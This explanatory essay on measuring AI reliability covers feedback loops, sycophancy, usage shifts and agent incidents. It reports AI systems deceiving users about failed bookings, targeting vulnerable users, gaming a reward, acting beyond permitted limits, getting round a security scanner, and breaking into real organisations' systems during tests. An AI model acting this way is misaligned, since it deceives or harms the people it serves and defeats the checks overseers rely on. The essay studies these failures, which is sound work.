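The feedback loop begins when some users rate ChatGPT's answers by clicking a button. A user may be more likely to click thumbs-up when ChatGPT calls a weak business plan brilliant than when it points out the plan's flaws. OpenAI turns the clicks into a reward for training, which makes the next version more likely to give the kinds of answers users approved of. That version affects what people ask for and expect, and OpenAI uses their clicks to train the version after it.

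*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. The paper analyses an idealised form of training that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(br), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and b is how strongly training favours high rewards. Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average multiplier than correcting ones.

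For example, take a model that agrees with a certain false claim 20% of the time. Agreeing answers have a multiplier of 1.5 and correcting answers a multiplier of 1. After training, the model agrees in

0.2 × 1.5 / (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 27% of cases.

If training pushes twice as hard, the multiplier becomes 1.5² = 2.25 and the share rises to 36%. A model that almost never agreed with the claim before training would change very little, so the damage is greatest where the model already gave mixed answers. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this bias predicted the direction in which a model's behaviour would change. Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising. To use this remedy, a developer would first have to measure the model's agreement with false beliefs,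 which OpenAI's release tests did not do.

There is less evidence about how a new version changes its users. OpenAI noticed that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. When the company replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. It is unclear from the complaints whether GPT-4o led these users to want warmth or attracted people who already wanted it.

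### When retraining settles down

Other kinds of prediction also change what they predict. If a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a developer deploys a model with settings θ. Ordinary testing assumes that this distribution is the same for every model, but here it depends on which model is deployed.

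"The best model" can therefore mean two things. A model is *performatively stable* if no other settings would do better on the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ when the forecast is 0.5 + θ. A forecaster who starts at θ = 0 and retrains on the results moves to θ = 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually 0.25. The model is then stable, because the forecast and the true chance of heads are both 75%. The optimal model has θ = 1/3 and forecasts 83% when the true chance is 77%. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with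 0.1875 for the stable model, because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin less random. A chatbot could likewise improve its measured performance by changing its users, which matters for anyone who monitors a system by outcomes it has influenced.

Repeated retraining does not always settle. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes a simple case in which each new model equals a fixed signal plus a multiple of the current model. To apply this to flattery, let the fixed signal be 1 unit, the amount that ratings would favour if no chatbot had influenced the users. Each unit of flattery in the current model then adds some further amount to what they reward next time:

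next = 1 + (feedback strength) × current.

| Feedback strength | Start | 1st retraining | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | settles at 2 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | grows without limit |
| 1.2, with a penalty that halves each result | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.09 | settles at 1.25 |

The process settles if the feedback strength lies between −1 and 1. Regularisation, a penalty on large values, can make it settle under any stronger positive feedback. Retraining can also make forecasts swing back and forth. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, any forecast below one half makes the outcome 1 and any other forecast makes it 0, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

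A feedback loop can make a reliability estimate out of date even if the loop eventually settles. In the top row of the table, the model shows 1 unit of flattery after its first retraining and 2 units once the loop has settled. Hardt points out that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives according to the fixed signal, but not the absolute numbers. A probability of failure is an absolute number, so someone has to measure it again after the loop has settled.

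In principle, a developer could predict where the loop will end from three successive versions, because the ratio of one change to the previous one gives the feedback strength. In the top row, the changes between versions are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the ratio is 0.5. The calculation fails if the fixed signal or the strength changes in the meantime. OpenAI changed several things at once in April, so its versions could not have given a reliable estimate of the feedback strength. It also withdrew the update within days. The episode is evidence that ratings can make a model worse, but it does not show that flattery would have kept growing with each retraining.

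### Experiments with simulated and real users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already simulated several rounds of training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the simulated users reacted to the model's answers, and the researchers trained the model on the most positive and most negative reactions. They used about 128,000 opening situations, covering therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

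Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that users could not see, and the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. Users then gave the failed booking a good rating, and a real traveller might not have discovered the failure until they reached the airport.

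At first, all the simulated users rewarded this kind of behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise those users from hints in their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else normal advice. This did not require any user to exploit the system deliberately. If such a model failed half the time with those users and never with the rest, its overall probability of failure on demand would be 1%. A test that included none of those users could run for years without detecting a failure.

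The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety data, even as three-quarters of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests, but those scores had often not worsened before the data was added. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about the error and started talking people out of their trips.

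These results depend on simulated ratings that Williams and colleagues designed to reward bad behaviour in certain cases, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. They got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but again without real users. The experiments show that models can learn a harmful way to earn good ratings when one exists, but not how often real people would give such ratings.

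Meta has tried something similar, with milder results. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which messages from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. Users gave one to about 1 message in 1,000. The team used the prediction as a reward in training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried three weights for the heart-emoji reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

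| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | up 9.7% | down 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | up 28% | down 16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The retrained models said goodbye more often, and the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes did so repeatedly while the user was still talking. Han and colleagues found this by reading the conversations. The problem did not show in the rate of hearts, which they had set out to raise.

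### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would let some volunteers try certain updates early, announce even subtle changes, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction than to their immediate reactions.

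GPT-5 was less flattering than GPT-4o, and in October 2025 Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. This fits the promises, but GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so its better behaviour doesn't show that the new release process works. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

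A later and much more trivial problem is more informative about the process. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward for the optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score metaphors about creatures highly. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

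OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI then included some of the model's answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, in the example answers used to train later models. GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause, and it had the same habit. The company removed the reward, filtered creature words out of its training data, and told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins when it ran in Codex, its programming assistant.

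Hardt's analysis of recycled text suggests why removing the reward mattered. If each new model learns only from a mixture of the last model's output and fresh text, any odd habit shrinks with every round. With nine parts recycled text to one part fresh, about a third of the excess is left after ten rounds. Recycling makes a habit fade more slowly, but something else has to make it grow, in this case the reward.

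The goblin habit was harmless, and user ratings did not cause it. But a reward had again produced behavior that nobody intended, and OpenAI again learned of it after release. The sycophancy tests it added in 2025 would not have caught this habit, because nobody would have thought to test for it in advance.

### Ratings as evidence of reliability

OpenAI's A/B tests compared versions of GPT-4o partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the April update to earn better ratings. Good results in those tests therefore showed that the training had improved ratings, but could not show whether users were getting better answers.

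Ratings can improve while a model gets worse. Suppose people describe bad plans to two versions of a chatbot. The old version endorses 20% of the plans and the new one endorses 50%. Users give a thumbs-down to 5% of the answers that criticise their plan, but to only 1% of those that endorse it. The new version fails two and a half times as often, yet the share of answers with a thumbs-down falls from 4.2% to 3.0%. A larger A/B test would make the company more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the new version was an improvement.

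Han and colleagues at Meta proposed using their heart predictor to decide on releases as well as to train models. Across ten earlier versions, the predictor's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave. None of those versions had been trained on the score, and the correlation may not hold for a version that has, because it can raise its score by saying goodbye. The predictor was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. The team would use it only together with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, and those checks would have to catch any failure that users like.

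OpenAI's only evidence that did not depend on ratings was the judgement of its own testers, which it gave less weight because it was subjective. A direct test could have been small. If testers gave each version in the invented example 200 bad plans and counted the endorsements, the gap between endorsement rates of 20% and 50% would be more than six times its standard error. The plans would have to come from a wide range of users, because the model that Williams and colleagues trained behaved well with 98% of users.

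## ChatGPT's changing uses and longer conversations

Even a test built from a wide range of users covers only what they were asking at the time. Over the year to June 2025, the share of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans that were about work fell from nearly half to about a quarter. Because of this shift, a failure rate that was accurate at the start of that year could have been wrong by the end, even if OpenAI had not changed the model.

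### A year of ChatGPT messages

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) measured this mix of uses from OpenAI's logs. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model, GPT-5 mini, classified each message, using up to ten earlier ones as context, so no researcher saw the text. The team checked the model's classifications against human judgement on a public set of chatbot conversations.

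| | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 451 million | 2,627 million |
| Unrelated to work | 53% | 73% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | 7% |

New users explain little of ChatGPT's shift away from work. People who had joined by mid-2024 changed their use almost as much as everyone else, so a tester tracking a fixed panel of users would have seen the shift too.

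The largest relative increase was in images and other media, whose share grew by a factor of 3.5. If requests within each topic were as risky as before, a clean record that supported a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 100,000 in mid-2024 would support only a pfd below 3.5 in 100,000 a year later. That assumption is doubtful because the topics are so broad. Practical guidance stayed at 29%, for example, but the mix of tutoring, workout plans and health advice within it could have changed a great deal.

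The logs are less informative about sensitive uses. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages over the year, which would be about 50 million a day at June 2025 volumes. Chatterji and colleagues think an earlier analysis, which ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI, relied on unrepresentative online posts. Their sample excludes deleted conversations and users who gave an age under 18. People may be more likely to delete a distressing conversation than a routine one, so the true share could be higher.

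### How much people delegate to Claude

People can also change how they hand over a task while asking for the same result. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, sorts conversations into five patterns. Two count as automation, because the user gives Claude a task and contributes little else. The other three are augmentation, in which the user works on the task with Claude or uses Claude to check something or learn.

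Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 showed that the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task, one form of automation, had risen from 27% to 39%. Automation overall had also overtaken augmentation. Anthropic found that this trend had reversed by November, with automation down four points to 45% and augmentation up five points to 52%. It noted that it had changed the product in the meantime, for instance by adding file creation. Augmentation stood at 53% in February 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

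For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February. Personal use of the Claude.ai website had grown from 35% to 42% since November, and coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%. Student holidays explain part of the fall. Newer users also tend to be more casual, and programmers were moving their work from the website to Claude Code.

A one-week sample can't distinguish a trend from the temporary effect of a school holiday, so Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day for the June edition. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A reliability bound based on failure-free use in May would therefore be at least eight times weaker for that day.

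These short cycles are the clearest evidence that an operational profile can change while the model stays the same. Comparisons a year apart also reflect new models and features, but Anthropic doesn't replace its models on a weekly schedule.

The June edition also rated how many decisions users left to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than Anthropic's chat and Cowork products, and about two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more for the same kind of output. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat and Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. If each prompt counts as one demand, a failure rate per demand therefore cannot carry over from chat and Cowork to Claude Code, or the reverse. A user who goes through 13 rounds also has more chances to notice a mistake before the post is finished.

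### A fivefold rise with the same model

Take an invented assistant that fails in one in a million ordinary conversations and in one in 1,000 long, emotionally charged ones. A demand here is a whole conversation. If the long ones make up 1% of use, then

pfd = 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1 in 100,000.

If their share grows to 5%,

pfd = 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1 in 100,000.

At a million conversations a day, failures rise from about 11 a day to about 51, even though neither kind of conversation has become riskier. Only one of those 51 comes from ordinary use.

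A developer who had measured the failure rates for short and long conversations separately could use their new shares of use to recalculate the overall rate immediately. But getting enough long conversations is difficult. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 long conversations without a failure. While long conversations make up 1% of use, a random sample would need 300,000 conversations to include that many.

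The developer would also have to know the shares, and classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of the long emotional conversations but also mislabels 1% of the ordinary ones as long and emotional. If the true share of long emotional conversations rose from 1% to 5%, the classifier's estimate would rise from 1.9% to 5.5%, making a fivefold increase look less than threefold.

### OpenAI on long conversations

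The rates in that example are invented, but OpenAI has acknowledged that long conversations can be riskier. In August 2025 Maria and Matt Raine said in a widely reported wrongful death lawsuit that ChatGPT had assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. On 26 August OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which describes people turning to ChatGPT for life advice and support, some of them in serious distress, and warns that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations.

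An OpenAI spokesperson repeated the warning the next day in a statement printed in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. The spokesperson said that safeguards such as pointing people to crisis helplines worked best in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. The statement did not quantify any decline.

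The Decoder reports that OpenAI later claimed an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. At that rate, it could still fail in nearly one of every 20 such conversations. The figure is also not a probability of failure on demand (pfd) for ordinary use, since challenging conversations are a small part of ChatGPT use. OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026, when its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for risks that emerge over time.

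A long conversation is more likely to include a failure than a short one, even if the model never gets worse, because it contains more answers. If each answer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing (an invented figure), a conversation of 10 answers would have about a 0.1% chance of including a failure, and one of 200 answers about a 2% chance. If the chance per answer also rose to 5 in 10,000 after the 50th answer, the 200-answer conversation would have a nearly 8% chance. Someone who sees more failures in long conversations therefore has to compare the failure rate per answer early and late in conversations before concluding that the safeguards have weakened.

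### Experiments with several turns

The best-known controlled experiment, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), tested ordinary tasks rather than safeguards. The researchers took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, tool use, arithmetic, captions and summaries, and split each one into pieces. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one arithmetic problem, the model has to work out how long a boy will need to make 60 snowballs. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he's ready for the snowball fight, and later gives his speed, his target and how fast the snowballs melt. The researchers tested 15 models, ten times on each instruction.

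Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces over several messages, and scores fell by 39% on average. Splitting the instruction lost little information, since models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original score. The change looks larger when measured by failures, which rose about eightfold for GPT-4.1 on the programming tasks, from 3.4% with the full instruction to 27.4% when it came in pieces.

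Most of the loss was in consistency. Laban and colleagues compared each model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores on the same instruction. The 90th-percentile score fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A model that solved a problem on one run could easily fail it on the next. Models tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too soon and then keep relying on it.

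Two simple remedies did little to help when GPT-4o received the instruction in pieces. Turning randomness down to zero still left a gap of about 30 points, although it cut the gap from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received the whole instruction at once. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn raised its average score on four of the tasks from 59 to 65, compared with 93 for the full instruction.

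Real users seldom reveal exactly one fact per message, so the size of the drop may be different for them. In other ways the test was lenient. The simulated user always supplied everything eventually and stayed on topic, and each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer. Laban and colleagues think real losses are probably larger. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

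Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation, arguing that the models keep their ability but misjudge what the user wants. They report a method that greatly reduces the loss. Which explanation is right matters for repairing a system, but it doesn't change a count of failures, because the user gets a wrong answer either way.

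### Does the drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that models' straying from their instructions levelled off over a conversation. If it grew with every turn instead, no test of short conversations could set a limit on failures in long ones. They compared three open models with GPT-4.1, which was given the user's original goal. At each turn they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each open model's predictions of the next words and GPT-4.1's, a measure that is zero when the predictions are identical.

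In one experiment, the models had to write in a formal tone with exactly three bullet points while a user kept asking for something chattier. It lasted eight turns. In another, the models played customers who were shopping or booking flights. The divergence moved up and down within a band and did not keep growing. Dongre and colleagues described this with a line,

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence,

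which has a resting point at −a/b if b is negative. With a = 4 and b = −0.2, for instance, a divergence of 10 tends to rise by 2, a divergence of 30 tends to fall by 2, and the process settles around 20. For the smallest Llama model they estimated a resting point of 20.4, or 17.6 when they restated the goal partway through.

The flat curves are better evidence than the fitted line, because a line fitted to a short series often slopes downwards even when nothing is pulling the value back. A steady divergence also doesn't mean a low failure rate, since a model can settle at a level where it often fails to follow its instructions.

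The levelling-off fits a result from Laban and colleagues. When they split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, two pieces were enough to make GPT-4o unreliable, and further splitting made little difference. Both experiments suggest that much of the damage comes early and then stops growing. Neither tested conversations close to several hundred messages long, so they do not contradict OpenAI's statement about long interactions.

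### Testing conversations that depend on each other

A test of single messages covers only the first turn, so its results put no upper bound on how often the model fails at the 80th message of an emotional conversation.

Replaying recorded conversations has limited value for testing a new model, because each user reply was written in response to the old model's answer. If the new model answers differently, the recorded reply no longer fits. Testers can use a second model to play the user, but simulated users have faults too. In Dongre and colleagues' shopping and flight experiment, it was the simulated customers that drifted.

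THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) notes that ChatGPT's ability to refer to past conversations makes it harder to keep safeguards consistent. If ChatGPT stores false information about a user, it can cause errors in later conversations too, so the outcomes of one person's conversations are related.

Suppose a company observes 100 conversations from each of 30 users and finds no failures. If all 3,000 conversations were independent, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the count by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of conversations per user and r is the correlation between two conversations of the same user. With r = 0.1, the 3,000 conversations are equivalent to roughly 275 independent ones, and the bound weakens to about 1 in 90. In the extreme case, where each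 user's conversations either all fail or all succeed, the company has only 30 independent observations and a bound of about 1 in 10.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A deployed model also receives far more requests than any test includes, so some will be riskier than anything the testers tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how risky the worst of these requests would be. A request that the model refuses on every trial may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. For a specific harmful answer, testers can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without generating thousands of answers.

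Jones and colleagues then look at the highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect that

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend the line. Here is how it works with invented numbers and a factor of 0.75:

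| Riskiest request in | −ln Q | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1 in 160,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 | test |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 160 | forecast |

To check the method, the researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but some misses were very large, so the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

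A tenfold error is large, but the forecast is still useful to a developer whose tests have found no failures. The method did better at predicting how often requests would cross a set danger level, where it was off by a factor of six or seven on average, compared with thousands for the bell curve. In a smaller trial that judged actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

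The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in requests. ChatGPT's users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. That is 18 million times as many as in a test of 1,000 messages. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but checking this would have been too expensive.

They also assume that requests in deployment follow the same distribution as test requests. They hope past requests will often represent future ones, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may apply it in new settings. A test on early users makes the two distributions more similar on release day, but doesn't account for later shifts.

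In the invented example, long emotional conversations grow from 1% to 5% of all conversations, or from 10,000 to 50,000 per million. A forecast fitted to the old mix would miss this increase. A developer could correct the forecast by testing long conversations separately and extending the fitted line to 50,000, but a random test set of 1,000 conversations from the old mix would contain only about ten long emotional ones.

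## AI agents given new tools and network access

A developer can correct a forecast for long conversations because the old record contains at least a few of them. But a chatbot without internet access cannot send a file to a stranger or publish something without permission, so when it is first connected, its record contains no cases of either. An AI *agent*, a model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps, can do both.

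### Failures that were impossible before

The probability that an assistant wrongly publishes a user's private material can be written as a × c, where a is the chance that it is able to publish anything and c is the chance that it publishes something it shouldn't when it can. Without a network connection, a is zero, so the product is zero whatever the value of c. Three million clean conversations support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in a million for the unconnected assistant, but they would have been just as clean if c were one half. Once the assistant is connected, its pfd depends on c, and nobody has data on c from real use. Tests with simulated tools can give some idea of c, provided the model behaves the same way with real ones.

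A new tool can also affect work the agent was already doing. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the tools available to agents while keeping the tasks the same. Of 11 kinds of alteration, adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points on a ten-point scale, even though the agents had managed the tasks without it. So failure rates on the old kinds of task need measuring again too.

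### OpenAI's long-running model

A change of model can cause new failures even when an agent's tools stay the same. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI posted on 20 July 2026, describes a clear case. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not shown.

In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, despite restrictions meant to block outside access. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record submissions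 cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Restoring an older model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can't undo an action like this.

Earlier models gave up when they met the same restrictions, so the restrictions appeared to make *a* equal to zero. This was true only for models that stopped trying, and the new model kept trying for an hour.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to obtain them. A security scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then worked around the scanner and reported doing so in its comments to the user.

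Many safety controls check one action at a time, and OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome. The failure count therefore depends on what the assessor treats as a demand. A task with 1,000 acceptable-looking steps and an unacceptable outcome counts as 1,000 successes if each action is a demand, but as one failure if the whole task is.

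OpenAI paused internal access because of such incidents. It wrote new evaluations based on them and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It therefore restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

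The replay is weak evidence about the overall failure rate. It covered only known kinds of misbehaviour, and because the model acts partly at random, it did not always repeat its earlier actions. OpenAI gave no counts. Even 30 replays without a serious miss would show only, at 95% confidence, that the chance of missing the next serious action was below about 1 in 10. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no harm because it timed out, for reasons unrelated to the safeguards.

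But OpenAI did not claim a failure rate, and it restored access only for limited, monitored use. Such use is a reasonable way to gain the missing experience of the system in operation, as long as the monitor catches serious failures before they do harm.

### The AI Security Institute's runs

OpenAI had tried to keep its model away from public sites, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse.

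Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI disclosed the incident publicly on 4 August, and a second testing organisation disclosed further cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

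AISI had given agents internet access so they could download the tools they needed. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. In effect, AISI had relied on an informal reliability estimate that went out of date.

Ten affected runs out of 122 is 8.2%. A standard way to put a range around such a share is the Wilson interval, which contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. With p = 10/122, n = 122 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

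(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

or 4.5% to 14.4%. The same formula gives very different ranges for the separate models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

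The overall 8.2% therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If it had used only Mythos 5, and the model had behaved the same way, the share would have been 21%.

Even the separate intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes the runs are independent. One agent left accounts and files that later agents found and used, and it also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

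These figures come from models tested with their filters off. The public doesn't get the models in that form, so none of the figures is a deployment rate. The task, a difficult hacking challenge, was also unusual, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. Some agents went beyond it even with correct instructions, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

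The rate in ordinary use could be thousands of times lower and still matter. If an agent service handled a million tasks a day, and each had a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to this kind of action, it would happen about once every ten days. A test of 122 runs would be too small to distinguish that rate from zero.

### When the testers are wrong about the test

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by reviewing its own tests and described the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

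Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but some of them did have access because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. In six runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Four of these runs, all by Opus 4.7, reached a database with several hundred rows of one company's production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it about an hour later.

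These tests measured what the models do when told that nothing is real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is plausible for the internal research model behind the third break-in, which stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the system was real and continued.

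The review covered 141,006 runs, so the affected share is about 1 in 23,500, compared with about 1 in 12 for AISI. The comparison means little, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access and did not report how many had a working connection. Runs without one could not have failed in this way, so they do not count as exposure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise using incident reports to study causes, and not reporting rates where nobody has recorded the exposure.

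The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic did not find them until late July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, which came from an evaluation by the same partner and involved the same mistaken assumption about internet access. A further scan found no others of similar severity. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

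### Tools that change after approval

An approved set of tools can also change gradually without the customer doing anything. Many agents use tools that other people maintain, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP *server* offers an agent one or more tools, such as a search for train tickets, with descriptions that the model reads to decide when and how to use them. After a customer tests and approves an agent with certain servers, the people who run those servers may change them.

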